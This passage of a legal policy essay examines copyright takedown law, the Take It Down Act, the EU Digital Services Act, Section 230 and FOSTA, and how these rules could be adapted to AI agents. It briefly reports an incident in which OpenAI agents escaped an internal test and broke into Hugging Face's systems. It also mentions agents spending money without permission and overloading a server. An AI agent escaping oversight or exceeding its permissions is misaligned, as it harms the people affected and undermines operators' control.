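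Cox also deleted millions of unread notices sent on BMG's behalf. It objected to their settlement offers, which asked subscribers to pay $20 or $30 to avoid a claim.

Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" is someone a court has repeatedly found liable. The Fourth Circuit rejected this, reasoning that people who had already faced lawsuits and damages would hardly need the threat of losing their internet connection. It also rejected Cox's argument that the damaging emails concerned only four customers. Cox had to prove that it met the safe harbor's conditions, and it had no example of a subscriber it had actually cut off after a final warning. The court acknowledged that providers need flexibility in writing these policies, but held that a provider must at least enforce the policy it has.

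Cox lost the safe harbor, but the Fourth Circuit still threw out BMG's $25 million verdict and ordered a new trial, because the judge had told the jury that it could find Cox liable if Cox merely should have known about the infringement.

The defendant in the second case, Motherless, had almost no written policy. It was a pornography site with 12.6 million pictures and videos and nearly 750,000 active users, and its owner, Joshua Lange, was its only employee. A film company, Ventura Content, found 33 clips from its movies there and sued without first sending a notice. Lange asked twice for the clips' addresses and deleted all the clips on the day he received the addresses.

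The site announced that it would terminate repeat infringers "when appropriate" but had no written criteria. Lange decided each case himself, considering factors such as the number of complaints, the time between them and whether the user seemed to be acting maliciously. The Ninth Circuit's *Ventura Content v. Motherless* (2018) held 2–1 that this satisfied the repeat-infringer rule. The majority reasoned that a company with many staff might need written instructions, but Lange had no employees to instruct. It also held that "reasonably" implementing a policy does not require perfection. Lange estimated that he had terminated between 1,320 and 1,980 users for possible copyright infringement, and Ventura identified only nine alleged repeat infringers he had missed.

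The majority also read the other conditions narrowly. Lange must have realized that some of his 12.6 million files were infringing, but that general awareness didn't disqualify him, because nothing made it obvious that Ventura's clips were. Being able to delete anything on the site didn't give him "control" under the statute, which requires substantial influence over what users upload.

Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, thought a jury should have decided whether this was a policy at all. Lange had described it inconsistently, at one point citing an automated system that he later admitted didn't exist, and had let one of his biggest uploaders reach a fourth notice. She also questioned the count of missed infringers, because it came from Lange's own casual records and the site couldn't identify people who uploaded anonymously. Ventura Content (2018) raised a similar objection in a petition to the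 Supreme Court, citing a user who had uploaded over 300,000 items in a year and kept his access despite numerous complaints.

The courts gave more weight to what a company did than to what it wrote, which seems right. Cox's written policy was far more detailed than Lange's, but Cox's emails showed that the company didn't mean to follow it. Still, Rawlinson's point about the records is strong. The majority noted that fewer than one in 100,000 active users was a repeat infringer who had escaped termination, but most active users had presumably never infringed anything. The share of actual repeat infringers whom Lange missed would be a better measure, but nobody could calculate it. Ventura struggled to prove failures because Lange kept poor records, whereas Cox's good records helped BMG defeat it. A safe harbor that tests performance without requiring records can therefore reward companies for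 keeping few.

### Evidence on the notices themselves

The most thorough study of takedown notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). It drew on Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. Over six months in 2013, the archive took in about 289,000 notices containing more than 108 million requests, an average of 375 per notice. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work the sender named with the material the sender wanted removed.

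The researchers judged 28.4% of the requests questionable, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Some of the material targeted by those requests may still have been infringing. About 4% of requests were plainly wrong because the targeted material didn't match the work. In one example not counted in these figures, a complaint about a song by the singer Usher targeted the film *House of Usher*. About 15% didn't clearly identify the work or the allegedly infringing copy, and about 7% raised a possible fair use defense. Other requests concerned websites that had already closed or complaints that weren't about copyright.

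In a separate sample of 1,732 takedown requests to Google's image search, a much higher share, 70.2%, were questionable. But one person sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding hers, 36.8% were questionable. The senders in this sample were mostly individuals and small businesses rather than companies using automated systems, so automation can't explain all the errors.

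Google was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* (2016). If that rate held for the main sample, Google would have honored more than 90% of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

Some copyright advocates criticized the study. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that press reports had applied the headline figure to all takedown notices, although almost all the notices in the sample were sent to Google. A post on a University of Akron blog called the data incomplete and said the recommended reforms consistently disfavored copyright owners. The first objection is correct, and Urban and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't extend to every kind of service. Google helped fund the work, but the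 study states that neither Google nor the other funder influenced the methods or reviewed the results before release. The headline figure may also be too low, because reviewers could no longer see the targeted material in about a quarter of cases and assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

Neither sample contained any counter-notices, but this is weak evidence that the remedy is broken, because almost all the requests in the main sample asked Google to remove search links. Section 512 ties the counter-notice procedure to material that a host stores for its own subscriber, so a search engine doesn't have to notify the owner of a page it delists. Surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices provide better evidence. The providers generally described counter-notices as impractical and rare.

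The interviews also showed that the system works for a large group of providers. Most of those interviewed received few enough notices for a person to read them. Problems were concentrated among a minority of services that received huge automated batches of notices and answered them with automated systems.

Deliberate abuse is harder to measure than error because the people responsible hide it, but a lawsuit that Google filed in California in November 2023 gives some idea of the possible scale. According to Google's complaint, two people in Vietnam used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, aiming to push competitors' pages out of Google's search results. The ban on knowing misrepresentation gave Google a basis for suing. A small shop that lost its search traffic this way could sue on the same basis, but it would have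 to find the culprits and pay for a federal lawsuit against defendants on another continent.

### Removing too much and removing too little

Users and copyright owners both have evidence for their complaints about section 512. Users complain that lawful material is removed. Defenders of the system reply that most requests go after piracy. More than two-thirds of those in the main sample concerned sites for finding or sharing files, and a poorly drafted request can still be aimed at an infringing copy. That reply is fair for film studios and record labels, but less so for the image search requests, most of which concerned social media, blogs and personal websites. Even a low error rate produces many errors at this volume, since one mismatched request in 25 amounts to over four million in six months.

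Copyright owners complain that they have to keep sending notices because someone soon uploads a new copy after one is removed. A review by CREATe, a British copyright research center, cites an earlier study that counted only 734 notices to Google over a period of years starting in March 2002. By late 2015, Google was receiving around 17 million removal requests a week. Many of the worst sites are abroad and ignore notices, which is partly why owners target search results instead.

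The usual reply is that Congress deliberately gave copyright owners the job of finding infringement because they know what they own and whom they have licensed, while a host often can't tell a pirated clip from an authorized one. Owners answer that a host can at least recognize a file it has already removed. Lange did this on his own with software that blocked exact copies, so a small site can do it. Recognizing altered copies takes more expensive filters, which can detect a song in a video but can't determine whether the use is fair. Smaller services told Urban and colleagues they feared that such filters would become the expected standard and that they couldn't afford them.

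After more than four years of study, the Copyright Office concluded in a 2020 report that section 512 no longer struck the balance Congress intended and disadvantaged copyright owners. It recommended clarifying the law instead of replacing it. The Office agreed with the Fourth Circuit that someone can be a repeat infringer without a court ruling against them, but thought that the Motherless decision required too little of hosts and that repeat-infringer policies should be clear, documented and public. It also found that the counter-notice timetable hurts both sides, because it can keep lawful speech offline for two weeks yet gives owners little time to prepare a federal lawsuit. It did not recommend requiring hosts to keep removed works from reappearing, and said the idea needed more study.

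The report and the study by Urban and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, because the Office asked whether the law gives owners the help Congress intended, while the researchers asked whether notices are accurate. A system can remove too much lawful material and also fail to keep pirated films off the internet.

### Two later designs

Two newer laws keep copyright's sequence of notice and removal but change most of the other rules. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated fakes. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers illegal content of every kind.

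| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | No fixed limit; decisions must be timely |
| Uploader's remedy | Counter-notice; restoration after 10 to 14 business days | None in the Act | Reasons for the decision, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body |
| False complaints | Damages if the sender knew | No specific penalty | Suspension of people who often send clearly unfounded notices |
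| Repeat offenders | Termination policy | No rule | Temporary suspension after a warning |
| Result of noncompliance | Loss of protection from damages | Civil penalties | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly revenue |

A website can decline section 512's conditions and defend copyright suits without the safe harbor, but it can't opt out of the Take It Down Act's requirement to remove nonconsensual intimate images. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the ban on knowingly publishing such images took effect in May 2025, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the requirement broadly covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content,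 and each violation can cost $53,088. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a site that ignored 100 could owe about $5.3 million.

Requesting removal of an image under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is fairly easy. On Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page, for example, requesters provide a signature, the location of the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent, and contact details. The Act doesn't require a sworn statement. It also protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to have been lawful, and gives the uploader no right to reply.

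There are good reasons to favor speed, since an intimate image can do lasting damage within hours and restoring a wrongly removed image does far less good than removing a harmful one early. But the Act sets a short deadline and heavy penalties for failing to remove an image, with almost no penalty for removing one by mistake, so a platform in doubt will remove it. Civil-liberties groups warned before the Act passed that people would use it against lawful material, such as news photographs or consensual adult work.

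So far, the record is mostly about preparation for enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platform duty, opened a complaint website. It also sent warning letters, Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports, and a dozen sites had received one by the day after the deadline. People can also use the complaint site to report platforms that haven't set up a request process, according to the FTC (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) told companies to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggested giving each request a tracking number. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what victims can do if a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours.

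That month, a court also imposed the first prison sentence under the Act. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. His case concerned an individual offender, so it doesn't show how platforms are performing. To show that, the FTC would have to publish how many valid requests platforms receive, how many they meet in time, and how often they remove lawful material.

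The Digital Services Act gives much more protection to people whose material is removed. The sender of a notice must explain why the content is illegal and where it is, and must normally give a name and email address. If the notice makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, the host is treated as knowing about the content and can become liable for it. A host that removes or restricts something must tell the uploader why, which law or rule it relied on, and whether it used automated tools. Online platforms, which are hosts that spread users' content to the public, must then offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and can't leave the decision entirely to software. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding, or to court. People whose notices a platform rejects have the same rights of appeal.

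Under the Act, a platform must temporarily suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, and temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. Before doing either, it must warn the person and consider the number of abuses, their share of the person's total activity, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intentions. The share matters because a film studio that sends a million notices will make more mistakes than a photographer who sends three. Section 512 requires a site to have a plan for removing repeat infringers, but the only statutory sanction for someone who repeatedly sends false notices is a lawsuit.

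Section 512 and the European law also punish procedural failures differently. When Cox failed to implement its policy, it lost its protection against every copyright claim for the period, including claims over subscribers it might have handled well. A European host that fails to explain a removal can face a fine and must compensate users for resulting losses, but it doesn't become liable for everything its users post. The European penalty is easier to match to the failure, but it requires a regulator with enough staff to find failures, whereas section 512 relies on plaintiffs such as BMG to expose them.

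Because these procedures cost money, the Digital Services Act exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and limited revenue from the rules on appeals and suspensions, but they must still handle notices and give reasons. Detailed rules don't guarantee that large companies will follow them. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made people take unnecessary steps to report illegal content and didn't let users properly explain their appeals.

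## The dispute over adding conditions to Section 230

Websites must meet certain conditions to qualify for copyright's safe harbor. Section 230 imposes almost none, and critics have argued for years that Congress should add some. Defenders reply that conditions would lead to expensive lawsuits and the removal of lawful speech. Both sides were thinking of websites, so some of their arguments apply poorly to AI agents.

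### What Section 230 protects

According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a defendant seeking Section 230's protection must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another "information content provider". A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A website is therefore generally protected whether it removes a post or leaves it up.

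Section 230's exceptions cover federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking, according to Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022). Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, so only Congress can add conditions to its protection.

Before 1996, defamation law distinguished publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable for a false statement even if it didn't know about it, while a distributor, such as a bookseller, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. In 1991, a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher in a $200 million libel suit, because Prodigy screened messages and advertised that it did. These rulings meant that a service faced less risk of liability if it didn't screen what its users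 posted. Congress wrote Section 230 largely to remove this disincentive to screen.

It was still unclear whether a service could be liable as a distributor once someone complained. Kenneth Zeran had a strong claim of this kind. In April 1995, an unknown person used America Online (AOL) to advertise T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's home phone number. Zeran told AOL the same day, but similar posts kept appearing, and within five days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for similar posts.

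Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) ruled for AOL in *Zeran v. America Online*, holding for the Fourth Circuit that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects it even after a complaint. He argued that liability after a complaint would lead services to remove whatever anyone complained about, since they would risk liability only for keeping a message. Services would also stop screening, since anything their own staff found would count as knowledge and strengthen a later case against them. Wilkinson pointed out that the person who posts a defamatory message is still liable, but Zeran said that AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person.

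### Proposals for conditions

Citron and Wittes (2017) argue in *The Internet Will Not Break* that Section 230 was meant to protect services that try to block abuse, and that courts extended it to services that welcome abuse. In one of their examples, a dating service ignored more than 50 reports that a subscriber was impersonating a man and falsely claiming that the man was interested in rape. Hundreds of strangers confronted him at his home and workplace.

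Citron and Wittes would keep Section 230's main sentence but limit it to a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". The service would have to show that its response was reasonable, and the standard would vary with its size and type. They expected Twitter to qualify despite the terrorist accounts on it, since in six months it had removed nearly 377,000 accounts for promoting terrorism. They doubted that Omegle would qualify. It paired strangers for video chats and warned users that sexual predators were among them. A service that failed the test would have to defend the case on its merits, but it wouldn't automatically be liable.

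A law that copied this wording would be ambiguous about which unlawful uses a service must address. The proposed text refers to unlawful uses in general, but Citron and Wittes say it requires steps against the particular illegality the plaintiff complains of. A dating service that moderated well overall but ignored one man's 50 reports might keep its protection under the text and lose it under their explanation. Citron (2023) later acknowledged that the article hadn't worked out how reasonableness would operate in practice.

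Another proposal would extend notice-and-takedown from copyright to torts such as defamation. Its appeal is certainty, because a service that received a valid complaint would know what it had to do and by when. But Wilkinson's first objection applies directly, and defamation complaints are harder to judge than copyright notices, which are themselves often flawed. A host can compare a video clip with a film, but it usually can't tell whether a restaurant gave a reviewer food poisoning. The PACT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill first introduced in 2020, would address this by requiring removal only after a court had found the material unlawful. That would stop most false complaints, but someone in Zeran's position would first need a court ruling about a post whose author he couldn't find.

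### The replies

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has long argued that much of Section 230's value is procedural, because it lets a service end a weak case before paying for the exchange of evidence. A reasonableness condition would make that harder, since whether a company acted reasonably depends on facts that a judge can rarely settle from the complaint alone. A company that would eventually win might still settle or delete the disputed post to avoid the expense.

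The Ninth Circuit has already weakened this procedural advantage. In August 2026, it ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a service whose defense fails in the trial court therefore can't appeal immediately. Trial judges can still dismiss cases early, so Mike Masnick overstates the effect when he argues, in an article in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, that the ruling removed the part of the law that mattered most. But a wrong decision by a trial judge now costs the company more.

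Some supporters of conditions take the cost objection seriously. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* accepts a duty to take reasonable steps but would combine it with changes to court procedure, an agency to oversee the duty, and a safe harbor or presumption. These additions would make early dismissal easier than under Citron and Wittes's wording, but would require a regulator.

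The other main objections concern speech and competition. Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform regulation, has collected studies showing that platforms facing liability remove lawful material. EFF (2023), the digital-rights group where Cope works, argues that human reviewers can't check everything before it is published, since YouTube users alone uploaded 500 hours of video a minute in 2022. Automated filters wrongly remove work by journalists, activists and artists, and many smaller platforms can't get even those. EFF expects some smaller platforms to close, which would leave more of the market to the largest companies.

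Citron and Wittes answer that abuse silences people too, because victims shut down their blogs and social media accounts to escape it. They also note that newspapers publish without this immunity. The point about victims is good, and people who count only deleted posts miss it. The comparison with newspapers is weaker, because an editor chooses each article before it appears.

### What happened after FOSTA

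Congress tested some of these predictions in 2018, when it narrowed Section 230 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). FOSTA let states prosecute websites, and victims sue them, over some conduct related to sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

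Craigslist closed its US personals section on March 23, 2018, two days after Congress passed FOSTA and before it became law. On April 6, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements. They charged its operators under older racketeering and money-laundering laws, and didn't need FOSTA because Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions.

Prosecutors rarely used the new crime in its first three years. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found one prosecution for the aggravated offense by March 2021, against the owner of the website CityXGuide. In an earlier case, a judge had acquitted the defendant of the basic offense. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that the older charges worked well.

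GAO also found only one civil suit under the new provision. The plaintiff sought $26 million, but the court dismissed the case, partly because some defendants were judges, who are immune from such suits, so it was a poor test of what a victim could win from a website. FOSTA also made it easier to sue websites under an older trafficking statute, and GAO's count leaves out those suits. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit limited those suits in a case against Reddit by requiring victims to show that the website's own conduct violated the federal trafficking law.

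*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 cities by how heavily they had used Backpage and Craigslist for sex advertisements. It found no effect of the shutdowns on prostitution arrests, reported sex trafficking, killings of women or rapes. Within six months, growth in advertising on other sites had replaced nearly all of what was lost, and about 75% of that growth was on offshore sites. GAO reports that this move overseas made it harder for investigators to gather evidence.

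Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, treats the study as support for his view that the law achieved nothing. The study doesn't quite establish that, because it measured the effect of two closures and relied on incomplete records of trafficking. An early draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, offers some evidence against his view. After FOSTA, prices for the youngest group of people sold on a review site rose 7–17% relative to prices for others, which could mean fewer minors were on offer. The evidence is indirect, because the site had no category for minors and customers guessed the ages. The draft also found that some surviving advertising sites had tightened their rules against underage advertisements.

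Surveys of sex workers suggest that the changes harmed many people whom the law wasn't meant to target. For *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who mostly worked on the street. Of the online group, 72.5% reported greater economic instability since April 2018 and about 81% had difficulty advertising. Some also lost websites they had used to check clients for a history of violence. The street-based workers didn't feel the same immediate effects. The sample wasn't representative, about a quarter of the online group lived outside the United States, and the survey couldn't separate FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure. In a letter to federal agencies, Senator Warren cites a later survey of 440 sex workers in which almost 80% had lost an account on at least one platform, though that figure doesn't show how many of the accounts closed because of FOSTA.

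Craigslist's decision supports the prediction that companies will give up lawful activity to avoid legal risk. But FOSTA is weaker evidence against a conditional safe harbor, because it didn't offer websites a list of practices that would keep them protected. Craigslist had to either close its personals section or accept an uncertain legal risk. Under a safe harbor with clear conditions, it could have kept the section and stayed protected by meeting them. If the conditions were too vague or expensive, an agent company might still react as Craigslist did and drop a useful function or leave it to foreign competitors.

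### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information that "another" information content provider supplied. U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines such a provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a company's model writes a false statement, the company seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it. Because the definition includes partial responsibility, a user's prompt can make the user a second provider without removing the company's own responsibility.

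The best textual argument for protecting AI systems is that Section 230's definition of covered services includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which could describe an AI system that summarizes web pages. But Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can generate content that goes beyond these functions, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*, though he said this at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 and not in a ruling. *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, by Brown, reports that former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover chatbots.

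AI companies could reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, says this defense should fail when the false claim didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter defend immunity for AI tools that websites offer to advertisers, on the grounds that the content depends on what the user enters and the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. Their argument is plausible when a tool repeats or formats the user's own claim, but less so when it adds a false one.

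The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* identifies a gap in Section 230's definition of a content provider. The user didn't write the output, the developer didn't choose the particular response, and the model isn't a legal person. This gap shouldn't help the company much, because as the defendant it has to identify another provider. Courts also seem reluctant to treat an AI system as the responsible actor. Techdirt's *negligence* archive describes an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling under the federal hacking law that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", though it is difficult to decide which person.

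The most direct rulings so far came on March 24, 2026, when a federal judge in California decided two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and generated images for the scammers, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he found Meta immune. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one reading of *Bouck* in which Section 230 does not cover new material from a model but may still cover text that the model copies word for word from others.

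Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it didn't know about the fraud, because software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when what software detects counts as a company's knowledge. A company that uses software to monitor its AI agents will face the same question.

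The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June, the judge held that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred these state-law claims. A company that loses Section 230 protection faces only the liability that other law provides.

Other courts have refused immunity for a company's own work. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which a court treated the data company LiveRamp as the provider of dossiers it had compiled on people. A Massachusetts court let claims proceed over Instagram design features that allegedly harm children. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks for early dismissal. But these rulings don't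 settle whether companies have immunity for their chatbots or agents. In two prominent chatbot cases in 2025, one against OpenAI over a false statement about a radio host and one against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, the courts ruled on other grounds.

Congress could end the uncertainty. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, and that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. A lawyer told Fortune that Hawley was anticipating that courts would extend Section 230 as far as possible. In December 2025, Senators Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a broader bill that would repeal Section 230 for everyone two years after enactment. Until Congress acts, anyone drafting a new federal claim over agents should state that Section 230 doesn't bar it, because the section can block federal civil claims as well as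 state ones. Citron and Wittes describe how it defeated suits against social media companies under a federal terrorism law.

### Which arguments carry over to agents

Many claims over agents don't concern publishing. Fowler's complaint about the eggs would be that an agent spent his money without permission, and a court could decide it without treating OpenAI as a publisher. Claims are more complicated when an agent handles information. Suppose an agent copies a false review of a plumber into a report for its user, then cancels the plumber's appointment because of it. The agent's company might have a Section 230 defense for repeating the review, but a much weaker one for the cancellation. If the agent wrote a false review itself and posted it on a website, the website would normally keep its protection, but the agent's company probably wouldn't have any.

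The argument from volume is weaker for agents, because software can check a payment before it goes through without a person reading everything the agent does. Wilkinson's point that the original wrongdoer is still liable also applies less well to agents. It holds when a user directs an agent to commit fraud, but when an agent makes a mistake while following an innocent instruction, there may be no other wrongdoer to sue.

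Concerns about lawful speech apply only partly to AI agents. Requiring an agent to get approval before it transfers money doesn't restrict anyone's speech. But agents also write emails, publish posts and do research, and a company that fears liability could make them refuse controversial but lawful work.

The objection about litigation costs applies almost unchanged to AI agents. Like a small website, a small agent developer cannot afford years of argument over what was reasonable. This favors conditions that a company can prove it met by producing a few documents early in a case.

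If protection for AI agents worked like the old distributor rule, and a company lost it whenever its records revealed a problem, the company would have a reason to keep fewer records or leave them unread. A condition based on knowledge should therefore depend on what the company does after it finds a problem, and give it a reasonable time to respond.

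## Adapting notices and repeat-offender rules to AI agents

The company behind an AI agent often learns that the agent has harmed someone only when that person complains. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. Suppose the service is a small shop's website, the traffic keeps customers out, and the owner wants it stopped. If she were a photographer whose picture had been posted online without permission, copyright law would give her a form to fill in and an address to send it to.

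A drafter could create a procedure for agents similar to copyright's and protect only the companies that follow it. Most of the steps have a workable counterpart, but tracing an agent to its operator and undoing its actions depend on tools that few companies have adopted.

### Why section 512 doesn't already cover this

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) concludes that the section 512 safe harbors largely don't apply to most stages of building and running a generative model. The safe harbor for hosts covers material stored "at the direction of the user", and *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) warns that generated content may not meet that description. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) gives three more reasons the safe harbors fit poorly: several companies share responsibility for an output, the provider helps to make it, and it goes straight to the user, so a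 copyright owner is unlikely to see it. The paper proposes graduated immunity, with different duties for data suppliers, model developers and deployers.

Takedown is also harder to define for a generative system than for a website, where a notice concerns one file. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that a notice to a generative system concerns future outputs, which may differ from one another and resemble the protected work in different ways. Filtering prompts and outputs solves only part of the problem.

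*Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) argues that this debate over formal coverage misses the point, because eBay had no safe harbor either and chose to reduce harm anyway. Goodyear's study of large platforms' trademark policies, which examined reporting requirements, repeat-infringer rules and counter-notices, offers some support. The platforms wrote those policies in response to a court decision, *Tiffany v. eBay*, without a statute like section 512. Companies can therefore run a notice system that no statute prescribes, though victims can't count on them to do so.

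In one respect, the procedure suits an agent better than a text or image generator. When the shop owner complains, there is a specific running task to stop, which uses an account and a set of passwords. But the fault that caused the problem, like a generated output, can return in a slightly different form.

### Who may complain, and what the notice must show

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. In a California oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses such comparisons to separate the power to stop a system from the knowledge needed to use that power well. AI agents are more like the refinery, because an outsider sees only part of what an agent is doing and a sudden halt can cause harm.

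A reasonable rule would let anybody report a problem but start the deadline only when the report comes from someone whose money, accounts, data or systems the agent affected, or from their representative. Other agents could also send reports, and Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expect these to become a valuable source of information about incidents.

The harder case is a website that objects to agents in general. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, which includes an AI assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on who "accesses" a website came from this dispute and lifted an injunction against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or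 Intruder* (2026) explains that the result depended on the product's design, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

If a safe harbor required companies to honor every such objection, a large retailer could exclude agents simply because they compare prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) supports restrictions proportionate to demonstrated harm and opposes indiscriminate exclusion. Under that approach, overloading a server or placing a batch of false orders would justify a notice, but a general objection to agents would remain a matter of contract.

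A complainant's notice about an agent should include what it did, exactly when, through which account, address or transaction, and whether it is still doing it. She should attach whatever evidence she has, such as a server log. She usually can't know why the agent acted as it did, so the rule shouldn't make her prove a defect or name the law it broke. She can swear to what she saw, which would be more useful than the oath copyright law requires about her authority to complain. If the company can fill a gap in the notice from its own records, it should have to do so.

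### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim can see what an agent did, and the model's provider can see which account paid for the model's work, but neither can easily connect the two. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first, Hugging Face had nobody to send a notice to. Perez recounts that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

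Chan and colleagues describe two tools that would help. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent, meaning the copy that works for a particular user with its own history and tools. It can also carry information such as safety certificates and link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a license plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone needs it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

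Existing ways to identify AI agents are weaker than the new tools. A login token identifies an agent to one service but can't connect its activity across several, and unrelated users may share an internet address. The new tools also carry risks, since thieves can steal IDs, leaks can expose users, and less anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, and found that few were easy to identify. Seven had published, stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. The researchers didn't test the agents' behavior, and some companies have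 probably improved their practices since.

Signatures matter because anyone can copy an unsigned label. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send websites signed statements of their identity, the user they represent and their purpose. *AI Identity* (2026) lists two standards efforts by the US agency NIST, an AI Agent Standards Initiative launched in February 2026 and a concept paper on agent identity that was open for comment until April 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chinese standards documents on agent identity codes and identity management.

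Companies can already buy products, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, to manage the identities of their own agents. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols establish only that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it. A safe harbor could partly solve this problem by requiring every protected company to give its agents signed IDs that lead to a public address for complaints.

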